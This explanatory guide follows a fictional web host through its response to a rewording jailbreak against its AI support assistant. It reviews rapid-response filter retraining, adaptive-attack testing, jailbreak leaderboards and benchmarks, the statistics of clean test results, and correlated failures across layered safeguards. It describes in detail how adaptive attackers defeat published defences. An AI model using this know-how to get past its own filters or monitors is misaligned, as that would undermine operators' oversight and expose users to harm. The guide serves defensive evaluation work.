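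A filter that searches for telltale text patterns did nearly as well against the original attacks but much worse against the variants. This matters for Tarnwick because an engineer can write a pattern filter on the first afternoon.

If Tarnwick retrained its own filter and got the same reductions, the method's success rate would fall from 87% to about 0.3%, and a variant's to about 5.6%. Tarnwick's rule of suspending customers after three blocked answers would also work again. An attacker using a variant would have about a 16% chance of succeeding before the third block (1 − 0.944³, if the attempts are independent).

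Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may not be enough when one harmful answer can do serious damage. The repair has to arrive before the attacker finishes. Anthropic expects that developing a weapon with its models would take dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a repair that takes ten days could interrupt the project. Breaking into an online shop, however, might take one evening. Tarnwick can therefore use rapid response to bring code repair back sooner, but not as a substitute for switching the feature off.

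Companies have since used versions of the idea. In its 2025 report, Anthropic said it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days. Its response depends on whether the jailbreak is public, how good and general its results are, how much work the fix needs, and how the fix would affect honest users. OpenAI trained an automated attacker to look for prompt injections against the Atlas agent and found a new class of them before seeing it used outside the company. It then retrained the agent for all users and strengthened the safeguards around the model. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the attacks' success rate before or after the update, so customers can't tell how much safer the agent became.

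*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account, describing how the Chinese security company Sangfor updates the guardrail it sells. The guardrail is a small model that screens conversations for other companies' AI systems. Staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and collecting at least 30 examples. Software then generates about 4,000 training conversations, checks them, keeps the hardest ones for the current guardrail along with some easier ones, and trains a new version. The whole process takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. Between April and June 2026 it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception involved a language that the data-generating models handled badly.

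Half of the training conversations are harmless, and some of these use the same unusual style as the attack. Without those examples, the guardrail might learn to block anything written in that style. In one case, the old version wrongly flagged 67% of harmless prompts written in a particular style, and the new version flagged under 2%. Tarnwick could do the same by rewording honest customers' questions with the researcher's method and including them in the training data.

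Sangfor releases a new version automatically only if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. The score falls both when the guardrail misses harmful requests and when it blocks harmless ones. Engineers can restore the previous version if something goes wrong. Sangfor also has a person confirm each threat, because an attacker could otherwise plant false examples that mistrain the guardrail. These are the company's own figures, and the system handles only single requests or single exchanges, while a Tarnwick customer may exchange messages with the assistant for an hour.

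### Whether repairs last

Peng and colleagues' results for unseen variants and some of Sangfor's results support Barton-Cooper and Gleave's view that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of attack. Ming and colleagues tested the final guardrail on three sets of prompts reproduced from published attacks. The guardrail had learned to resist the same general kinds of attack but had not trained on these prompts, and it scored between 92 and 97.

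Results against expert attackers are less encouraging. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI made repairs between rounds. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, reports that the institute needed only hours to develop a jailbreak of Fable 5 that worked in single exchanges, and only days to extend it to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

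These results differ largely because the attackers had different opportunities. Peng and colleagues chose their variants in advance, and nobody redesigned an attack after studying the retrained guard, whereas the institute's testers could try again after each repair. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who learn how a rapid-response system works may find ways to exploit it. A repair may therefore keep out people who copy a published prompt long after an expert has found a way round it. That helps Tarnwick a lot, because its imagined attacker is a novice with a free weekend, but only until an expert publishes a new prompt that gets past the repair.

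An attack that returns in altered form can also be hard to recognise as new. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) tests a detector meant to notice when attackers start using a method it hasn't seen. Across eleven such methods, the detector did worse the more closely a method resembled one it already knew, with a correlation of 0.98 between distance and detection. Staff could make the same mistake by treating a slightly altered attack as one they think they have already blocked. Tarnwick should check whether the repaired filter blocks each new example, even if it looks familiar.

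### Blocking a technique and restoring an assumption

Tarnwick's filter could catch harmful answers only if they resembled old support tickets. After retraining, it can also catch those that resemble the researcher's examples or imitations of them, but it will still miss others. The developer's refusals have the same problem. A classifier can stop people from using the rewording method, but the register's assumption that the model recognises a harmful request in any wording is still false.

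Sangfor's results show that repairing a guardrail against one attack may help little against the next. Its original guardrail scored 58 on a new way of disguising harmful requests. By the time the company had to deal with that disguise, the guardrail had been through five updates, two of which trained it to detect other disguises, and it scored 69. Training on the new disguise itself raised the score to 97. The earlier training had generalized somewhat, but most of the improvement came only after engineers had examples of the attack.

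Restoring an assumption usually means changing what the safeguard examines or how it works. Anthropic, for example, replaced its separate classifiers for questions and answers with one that examines both together. The company's 2025 report allows weeks to months for attacks that reveal "fundamental vulnerabilities", because these may require entirely new defences. When the developer tells Tarnwick that it has fixed the problem, Tarnwick should ask whether it has blocked the reported method or changed the reason the method worked. A fix that arrives within a few days probably only blocks the reported method.

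Tarnwick can also rely much less on the assumption by having an engineer restrict the repair account. The row for refusal training stays in the register because the assistant may still give harmful advice.

### The following weeks

Emergency restrictions tend to stay in place because nobody wants to be responsible for lifting one too early. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company relaxed a very broad block, though it had imposed this block as a precaution and not in response to a break. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a weaker model. This let people use Fable 5 for other subjects while researchers worked on a more precise classifier. They rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained it. By 7 August they had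 cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%.

Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally blocks harmful and dual-use research questions, but it doesn't say how many the classifier misses. A deployer can't judge a relaxed safeguard by false alarms alone, because switching the safeguard off would remove all of them. Changing the rules can also reduce false alarms. Anthropic reported 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1, partly because it now lets people use the model to find software vulnerabilities. Tarnwick should measure missed attacks and false alarms on the same day, with the same version, before it lifts each restriction.

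### Tarnwick's first week

Here is how the week might go, with invented events and figures.

- Monday 5 October, 09:40. The researcher's report arrives. An engineer sends the assistant five of her requests and gets four harmful answers.
- Monday, 10:15. The head of support engineering switches off code repair and leaves billing answers on. A notice in the support window tells customers to ask staff for repairs. An engineer pauses the deletion of logs, and the vendor manager telephones the developer.
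- Monday, 16:00. Staff apply the method to 30 new requests, and the assistant answers 25. The filter blocks none of them. The owners mark two rows of the register as refuted.
- Tuesday 6 October. A search of the past 30 days finds no edits to a site that the customer didn't own. Older records no longer exist.
- Wednesday 7 October. Two employees read 412 conversations that the prompt search flagged. They find the researcher's tests and several honest questions, but no misuse. The search caught 30 of the 40 requests that an engineer had hidden in the copy, so they record "none found" rather than "none".
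- Thursday 8 October. An engineer restricts the repair account to one site at a time, and a colleague confirms that it can't open a second. Another engineer generates 1,000 imitations of the attack, adds harmless questions in the same style, and starts retraining the filter.
- Friday 9 October. The new filter blocks 49 of the 51 harmful answers that the assistant gave during the two tests. It also blocks 3% of harmless repair answers, up from 1%. The developer has reproduced the attack and expects to update its classifier within ten days, but won't say which of its safeguards failed. Code repair returns during office hours, with a person approving every edit.
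- Saturday 10 October. A shop owner complains that the filter blocked advice on cleaning up her own hacked site. Staff answer her by hand and add the exchange to the harmless examples.
- Sunday 11 October. An engineer alters the wording method slightly and gets nine harmful answers past the new filter in 20 attempts. She leaves the two rows marked as refuted, and human approval stays on.

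## Re-testing a safeguard after a new attack

On Friday, Tarnwick's retrained filter stopped all but two of the harmful answers from the first tests. That test replayed attacks the engineers already had when they trained the filter. On Sunday, one of the engineers tried altered wording designed after the filter was finished, and it got past the unchanged filter in nine of 20 attempts. If Tarnwick had stopped testing on Friday, it might have let the filter approve repairs without a person.

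### Lessons from image classifiers

Researchers met this problem earlier in software that recognises images. Someone can alter an image so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the classifier mislabels it. By 2018 researchers had proposed many defences and often tested them with software that calculates which small changes will mislead a classifier.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven worked mainly by preventing the usual attack software from finding misleading images, although such images still existed. Using attacks fitted to each defence, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. The creators of one had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible", but an attack of that kind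 cut the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero. The claims for the remaining two defences stood, but their protection was modest. Under attack, one classifier labelled 47% of images correctly and the other 15%.

Athalye and colleagues count an attack as adaptive only if it is designed after the defence is complete. If engineers then change the defence, the next attack has to take the change into account. Once Tarnwick has retrained the filter on Sunday's 20 attempts, it therefore can't reuse them as an adaptive test.

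Researchers took the advice, but it didn't solve the problem. Almost none of the new defences had faced adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third had in 2018, and nearly all had by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen defences they chose from leading conferences. Defenders had often reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen. A vendor's statement that it "tested against adaptive attacks" is therefore not enough on its own, and Tarnwick should ask how the testers adapted those attacks to the safeguard in question.

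### Twelve defences for language models

Developers of defences for language models later went back to weaker tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that many developers relied on fixed collections of old jailbreaks, or on general-purpose attack software with a small budget. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They chose the automated attack most likely to defeat each defence, and also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers.

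The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. The MetaSecAlign paper, for example, reported 2%, and the Data Sentinel paper reported that its method missed almost no attacks. When Nasr and colleagues tried a benchmark's fixed attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, success rates were as low as 1%, but adaptive attacks succeeded far more often.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
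|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks or repeats trusted text in the prompt | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective instruction, chosen by software | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on known attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on known attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screens text with a separate classifier | Over 90% |
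| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Runs a hidden check that the attacker doesn't know about | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs a hidden check that the attacker doesn't know about | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests and models differed. They also come from attackers with plenty of computing power, so they show that a determined attacker can succeed but not how long it takes. The automated attacks on the separate classifiers also had access to each classifier's confidence score, which Tarnwick's customers can't see. Nasr and colleagues still consider such classifiers useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers, the kind named in Tarnwick's register.

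On a selected set of cases, the human attackers as a group succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. A deployer who can afford only one kind of test might learn more from hiring a skilled person than from buying more computing power, though one tester can't match several hundred contestants.

### Defences that held in 2026

Later tests mostly support Nasr and colleagues. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares seven of the same defences on a small open model. Fixed attacks again made the defences look stronger than they were.

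One defence did hold in an adaptive test. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements of defences against an AI attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds to make models reveal secrets. Over more than 20,000 attacks, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary program code that checked each reply before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Code can search for a known secret much more easily than it can recognise harmful advice, so Tarnwick can't expect the same result from its filter. The code check is more like the limit on the repair account, which ordinary software now restricts to one website whatever the model does.

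Anthropic's newer classifiers also did well. Attackers spent over 1,700 hours trying and failing to get full answers to all eight of Cunningham and colleagues' test questions, and the system refused only 0.05% of real traffic. The test was serious, but Anthropic arranged it itself.

Smaller studies need more caution. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports that a new defence held against two kinds of adaptive attack. One used standard prompt-injection patterns and the other targeted only one of the defence's components, so attacks fitted to the whole system might do better. *RAISED* (2026) is a good example of caution. It reports trying an adaptive attack on its own defence and others, but in most cases the attack software never got a signal it could learn from. The paper states that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and leaves the question open.

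### Running the re-test

Before testing, Tarnwick should write down whom the test imitates, what that person knows and how many attempts they get. Tarnwick can reasonably limit the attacker, because it wants to know whether its filter will stop a customer with a free weekend, but it should always report the limit beside the result. Athalye and colleagues object to limiting the attacker's computing power, since a defence isn't stronger merely because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one, but they are asking whether a technique works at all. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries but only 66% at the highest limit. Tarnwick could run one test with 150 attempts, for a customer who has found a published prompt, and another with a week of an expert's time.

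The next step is to reproduce the reported failure without causing harm. Tarnwick can use a copy of the assistant that holds no customer data and can edit only mock websites. Tarnwick should get the developer's agreement first, or the developer's monitoring may suspend its account. Two named employees should run the test and delete the harmful answers after scoring them.

They should first run the test with the filter off. If the researcher's original requests no longer work even without the filter, the developer may have updated its own classifier, and the test can't show whether Tarnwick's filter would have stopped them.

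The tester then varies the attack by applying the method to new requests, changing the wording, and spreading some requests over several messages. She should know how the filter works and see what it blocks, so that she can revise each attempt. Customers won't know as much, but a test that depends on their ignorance will be out of date as soon as somebody publishes those details.

Tarnwick should record what each layer did as well as what finally reached the customer. Suppose the records from Sunday show that the assistant answered 17 of the 20 requests and the filter blocked eight of those answers. The model refused about as rarely as before, but the share of harmful answers the filter blocked fell from 96% to 47%. The person approving edits might have caught all nine that got past the filter, in which case Tarnwick would not have noticed the drop if it had looked only at edits that reached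 a website. Testing only the separate layers, however, can miss mistakes in how engineers connected them.

Somebody also has to decide which answers count as harmful. Software can score thousands of answers, but Nasr and colleagues warn that automated raters can be fooled, and the team checked every successful attack by hand. Tarnwick's tests are small enough for a person to do the same.

The same test should also measure false alarms. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for measuring how much useful work a defended system still does compared with an undefended one, and how often it asks a person for approval. On Friday, Tarnwick's filter blocked 3% of harmless repair answers. At 1,500 repairs a week, that is about 45 annoyed customers, up from 15. If a second retraining stopped every attack but blocked 20% of harmless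 answers, staff would have to handle 300 repairs a week by hand.

Finally, Tarnwick should add the attack to its regression set, a collection of old failures that it runs again after every change. Each entry should include the request, the correct result, the date and the model version. Engineers will want to train the filter on these examples, but Tarnwick should keep perhaps half of them out of training, because a filter will pass on examples it was trained on without having become any better at recognising new attacks. Even a pass on the held-out examples shows only that an old problem hasn't come back.

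### How much a clean test proves

Suppose Tarnwick retrains the filter on Sunday's attacks and tries 300 new requests, reworded in the same general way, and none succeeds. If each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If 300 attempts to break a safeguard all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%. After 1,000 failures, the upper bound falls to about 0.3%. Statisticians use the rule of three to approximate this bound, dividing 3 by the number of attempts.

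Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same reasoning to plan tests. To rule out a harm rate of 1% with 95% confidence, a tester needs 299 clean results, and to rule out 0.1%, about 3,000. Kaur checked eight published test suites against these kinds of requirements and found them large enough for common kinds of harm but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

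A low success rate per attempt, *p*, may not protect Tarnwick, because attackers can try again. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 150 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 78% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.3% | 3% | 36% | 95% |

Even after 300 clean results, a customer with 150 attempts could have a 78% chance of getting something harmful. Suspending customers after three blocked answers reduces that chance if the filter is what stops the failed attempts.

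The bounds also assume that the attempts are independent, and 300 attempts often provide much less information than they seem to. If Tarnwick sends 30 requests ten times each and nearly always gets the same response to a given request, it has effectively run about 30 trials, and the upper bound is close to 10%.

Adaptive tests give even fewer trials, because each attempt builds on the last. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, counts a whole adaptive attack as one trial, however many steps it takes. If Tarnwick hires five testers and all of them fail, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar testers who would succeed is 45%.

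A skilled tester's failure to break a system can be good evidence that the system is strong. Kaur shows that the value of this evidence depends on how differently the tester performs against weak and strong systems. Suppose a tester breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones. If she fails against Tarnwick's assistant, the odds that it is weak fall to a ninth of what they were. If she instead breaks 85% of strong systems, her failure lowers the odds by only a third. A high success rate alone is therefore a poor reason to hire a tester, and Tarnwick should also ask which systems the tester has failed to break.

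These calculations apply only to the kinds of attack that were tested. Even if Tarnwick had sent the assistant 1,000 plainly worded requests in June without getting one harmful answer, the researcher's method might still have worked 87% of the time in October.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI's leaderboard compares models on a scale that few deployers could afford. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) divided known jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, into 67 building blocks that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Software picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced attacker chose another 500. The team tried them on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

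Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so each combination had to pass three rounds for a given model and subject:

1. It had to work on at least half of eight requests.
2. It had to work on at least half of 24 new requests.
3. It had to work on at least 75% of all 72 requests, and the team then counted it as a universal jailbreak.

The final results, from the week of 13 July for three of the models and two weeks earlier for Gemini, fell into two groups.

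| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The cyber results are especially relevant to a web host. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts Grok's cost for cyber requests at $24. Timm and colleagues also estimated that finding a first universal jailbreak for these requests and confirming that it was reliable would cost an attacker $206 for Grok and $581 for Gemini. The models rank in the same order under either method, though the amounts differ. These estimates assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

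The $14,200 is an estimate of the least an attacker would probably have to spend to find a universal jailbreak in Fable 5 or Sol, if one exists. The team found none, so it used the rule of three to calculate the figure. The estimate applies only to attackers who search the same way the team did, and the UK AI Security Institute's experts searched differently when they broke GPT-5.6's safeguards.

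FAR.AI calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", mainly because Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to a model's responses, which would have cost too much to run against so many requests. Nasr and colleagues had used such attacks to defeat defences that passed fixed tests. FAR.AI also held some attacks back and tested only chat, not assistants that can use tools. Its scoring software missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks in a human-checked sample and counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes. The two weaker models are therefore probably somewhat worse than their scores suggest.

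The leaderboard doesn't measure false alarms either. All 360 requests are harmful, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. In a separate check without jailbreaks, Fable 5's service blocked all of them before the model could answer. Blocking them was right, but the result doesn't show customers how often Fable 5 blocks legitimate questions.

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards along with the results. Under version 1.0, no known or easily found jailbreak of the kinds in its collection should reliably get usable help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass casualty. Deployers can use the standard to rule out a vendor whose model fails, since that model lacks protections that competitors already use. The standard is less useful for approving a vendor, because a model that passes may still be vulnerable to other attacks.

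### MLCommons' benchmark

MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks, has one that measures how much worse a system behaves under attack than with plain requests. In February 2026, it published a classification of jailbreaks and stressed that this wasn't yet a benchmark. In October, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) reported the first full results, for eight open-weight systems, in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They used 264 requests, first in plain form and then with known jailbreaks. Their measure, the Resilience Gap, is the share of safe responses to the plain requests minus the share under attack.

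Under attack, the average rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, or about 7.6 percentage points. This average covers eleven kinds of attack, but a real attacker would choose the most effective one. Results also varied widely between systems. The rate rose by an average of about 21 points in the three smaller systems but fell in three of the five larger ones.

Maple and colleagues don't treat the larger systems' improvement as proof of strength. A system might refuse any prompt that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless requests in the same style. Tarnwick can check for this with reworded honest questions like those it used to train the filter, as long as it writes new ones for the test. The benchmark's automated judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe, whereas FAR.AI's software more often missed harmful ones. When a deployer compares scores from two benchmarks, some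 of the difference may come from the judges' different errors.

### Testing without the attack details

Tarnwick was fortunate to have the researcher's prompts. MLCommons withholds its attacks, and FAR.AI redacts details of its successful attacks. A deployer can still learn a lot without this information.

A deployer can ask the finder or the developer to run the attack on a copy of its assistant and send back only the number of attempts and successes. It can also write its own attacks from the public description. If these work, the deployer knows its safeguard is vulnerable, but if they fail, it may have guessed the details of the original attack wrong.

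Engineers can also test the other safeguards without an attack, by assuming that the broken one has failed completely. At Tarnwick, an engineer could replace the model in the test copy with a short program that always tries to edit somebody else's website. If the repair account blocks every attempt, the company knows that this protection doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. The same program could send harmful answers to the filter, though staff would have to write them, and real ones might look different.

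For anything more, Tarnwick needs an outside tester. FAR.AI will consider requests for its unredacted report from governments, AI safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers. MLCommons lets authorised auditors and trusted researchers review its evidence. As a web host, Tarnwick doesn't fit either description, but a security company it hires might. Tarnwick should tell the tester how its safeguards work and get the developer's written permission. The contract should require the tester to report the hours spent, the number of attempts and every approach that failed, so that Tarnwick can tell whether a safeguard held because it was strong or because the test was short.

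Suppose Tarnwick pays for five days of testing in late October, after the 300 clean results. On the third day, the tester finds a new wording that gets harmful answers past the filter in 11 of 20 attempts. The earlier results were accurate for the wordings Tarnwick had sampled, but those didn't include this one. The tester spends the last two days trying to alter a second customer's website and fails, so the restriction on the repair account holds even when an attacker can get the model to comply.

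### When to test again

A model update is the most common reason to repeat the tests, and a newer model isn't always safer. Using expert combinations, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In each of the other four subjects, including cyber, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, so a deployer that tested only biology would have recorded the update as an improvement.

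Vendors can also change a safeguard without changing the model. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, before Anthropic relaxed its block on biology questions, so the July biology score applies to a stricter system than the one customers now use.

| Event | What may have changed | What Tarnwick should run |
|---|---|---|
| A new class of attack | Earlier tests contained nothing like it | Variants of the attack, on each layer and on the whole system |
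| A model update | Refusals may be stronger on some subjects and weaker on others | The regression set, new adaptive attacks and harmless requests |
| Fine-tuning, or further training on the company's own data | Training alters the whole model, so refusals may shift too | The same tests as for a model update |
| A new tool | A harmful answer may become a harmful action | The tool's restrictions, with the model assumed to have failed |
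| A change to a filter's rules or threshold | It may miss more attacks or block more honest customers | Missed attacks and false alarms, on the same version |

Tarnwick should also set a date for the next adaptive test, perhaps every six months, because attackers get better tools even when the assistant doesn't change. The regression set can run automatically after every update. The outside tester costs far more, so Tarnwick might hire her only for new attack classes, major model updates and any tool that can change a customer's website.

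## Deciding how far to rely on the technique afterwards

By the end of October, Tarnwick's filter had stopped 300 reworded requests in a row and then let harmful answers through in 11 of a paid tester's 20 attempts. Tarnwick can easily justify leaving the filter on, but it is harder to decide how far to rely on it when setting what the assistant may do, such as whether repaired code can go to a customer before a person has read it.

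### Four levels of reliance

Reliance is how much of the argument that a deployment is safe rests on a given safeguard. A deployer can sort its safeguards into four levels:

| Level | How the safety argument counts the safeguard | If it misses an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sole barrier | Its miss rate is the whole risk | Harm follows |
| One of several barriers | Its miss rate, times the share of those misses that the other barriers also miss | Another barrier may stop the attack |
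| Source of warnings only | It stops nothing, but its alerts may let staff step in sooner | Staff find out later, or never |
| None | It doesn't appear in the argument | The argument is unaffected |

A safeguard at the lowest level may still run, as long as nobody later points to it as a reason to loosen something else.

Relying on a single barrier is sometimes justified. The limit on the repair account held even when testers assumed that the model had failed completely, so Tarnwick could reasonably rely on that limit alone to prevent edits to other people's shops. An ordinary bug in the account system could still let such edits through.

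A safeguard that only gives warnings can matter more than its limited role suggests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes staged monitoring in which activation classifiers only raise concerns for later stages to examine. If those stages examine nothing else, the operator relies on the classifiers for every warning it gets.

### How the level depends on the attacker

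Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a probe that scored a harmful prompt higher than a harmless one about 93% of the time when nobody was trying to fool it. They set its threshold to block 1% of ordinary instructions, then ran attack software that took the probe into account. The probe blocked none of the attacked prompts, because the attack had moved their scores into the range of harmless ones.

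That probe is worthless as a barrier against someone who targets it, but it can still catch people who ask for something harmful without disguising it. One break can therefore lower the same safeguard by different amounts for different attackers. Here is how Tarnwick might rate its filter:

| Attacker | Evidence | Level |
|---|---|---|
| A customer who asks in plain words | An earlier version blocked 90 of 100 harmful answers in June | One of several barriers |
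| A customer who copies the researcher's wording | 300 attempts failed | One of several barriers |
| Someone who studies the filter | The tester succeeded in 11 of 20 attempts | Source of warnings only |

The difference between the last two rows can disappear quickly. If somebody publishes the tester's new wording, a novice can do whatever the tester did, and Tarnwick should then treat the filter as a source of warnings when the user might have seen the prompt.

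Deployers can also set different limits for different accounts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company makes the model refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers higher-risk, and uses more context when monitoring those users. Tarnwick could similarly require a person to approve repairs for new accounts or for customers with several recent refusals. But someone with a working prompt may have a clean record, so requiring approval for riskier accounts is a poor reason to drop it for everyone else.

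### What a passed test is worth

Suppose the developer announces that a new defence has passed a test. Before hearing the result, Tarnwick thought there was a 20% chance that the defence was robust, meaning that it would withstand attacks designed specifically to break it. That estimate may be too high, given how many published defences have failed adaptive tests. All figures in this example are illustrative.

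If the test used a fixed collection of old attacks, a robust defence would pass 95% of the time. A weak one would also pass 70% of the time, because its creators could prepare for those attacks. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a defence that passed is robust:

(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.70) = 0.19 / 0.75 ≈ 25%

The announcement should therefore barely change Tarnwick's mind. Now suppose that the testers designed their attacks for this defence, and that 90% of robust defences and 10% of weak ones would pass:

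(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%

The chance that a defence is robust falls to 4% if it fails the fixed test and to just under 3% if it fails the adaptive one. Tarnwick can therefore use the cheaper fixed test to reject defences, and pay for the adaptive test only when it is considering relying on a defence more heavily.

Even 69% leaves almost a one-in-three chance that the defence is weak. Tarnwick might accept those odds for one of several barriers, but not for the only barrier against serious harm. The 69% would be lower if the tester were less skilled.

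### When several layers fail together

Defence in depth means using several safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends it for AI and compares it to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing against an infectious disease, which are each imperfect but together reduce the risk substantially. According to the report, defence in depth is unlikely to be enough on its own. The comparison also understates the difficulty of defending AI, because attackers, unlike a virus, can study all the safeguards to find a weakness they share.

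A calculation shows how much a shared gap matters. Suppose refusal training misses 5% of harmful requests, a probe misses 10% and a classifier misses 2%. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

Then someone finds an attack that gets past the refusals 90% of the time. When it does, it also gets past the probe 80% of the time. The classifier still misses only 2%:

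0.90 × 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.0144, or 144 in 10,000

If the attack had affected only the refusals, the result would have been 18 in 10,000. The shared weakness makes it eight times worse, which Tarnwick would miss if it updated only the refusal figure after hearing about the attack.

A less dramatic overlap can also invalidate a safety argument. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the formula for the share of inputs that two safeguards both miss, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses:

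*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

In June, Tarnwick multiplied the model's 5% failure rate by the filter's 10% and got 0.5%, below its 1% limit. If the two failures had a correlation of just 0.1, the true figure would have been about 1.2%, rising to 3.8% at a correlation of 0.5.

### Why safeguards share weaknesses

Tarnwick's refusals and filter both depended on familiar wording, so one method of rewording defeated both. Safeguards can also fail together if they share training data, an underlying model or an administrator who can switch them all off. A similar problem arose in software engineering long before language models. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites a well-known experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of a program did not fail independently, although engineers had hoped they would.

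*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that AI makes the old problem worse when models from the same family write software, defend it and test it. It cites evidence that different models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model judging other models favours those similar to itself. A second filter from another company may therefore protect Tarnwick less than it expects, particularly if both companies built their filters on similar language models.

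Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use an extreme example to show why it matters whether safety techniques fail together. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, all ten fail at once in one in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, all ten fail in 10% of cases, and using ten techniques is no safer than using one. Dung and Mai compared seven ways of training or designing safe AI with seven conditions that might make them fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the conditions affect several techniques. Their analysis is theoretical and deals mostly with how developers train models, so it gives no failure rate for a deployed filter.

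One of their recommendations does apply to deployers. A technique that fails more often can be the better addition if it fails in different conditions. For example, Tarnwick might be choosing between a second text filter that normally misses 5% of harmful edits and a human check that misses 20%. If the rewording method raises the new filter's miss rate to 80% and doesn't affect the person, the human check will miss a quarter as many harmful edits as the filter when attackers use that method.

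### Evidence from tests of whole systems

Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested whether layers fail together. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, and attacked it with 100 harmful requests. The safeguards included two text filters, two probes and a guard model that classifies prompts and answers.

One paper found that researchers had been confusing different measurements. A tester can attack each safeguard separately and compare which harmful requests get through, or send identical prompts to two safeguards and count how often both miss. A deployer needs to know how often someone will get past the whole system, and neither result predicts that. A prompt written to get past one safeguard may be easy for another to catch, and one safeguard may alter the text that the next one receives.

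The safeguards tended to fail on the same requests, but the reason was unclear. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the model twice with no safeguards, the two runs succeeded on much the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62. None of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation. Much of the overlap arose because some requests are easier to get answered than others. If that is the main cause, replacing one safeguard with a differently designed one may not help much.

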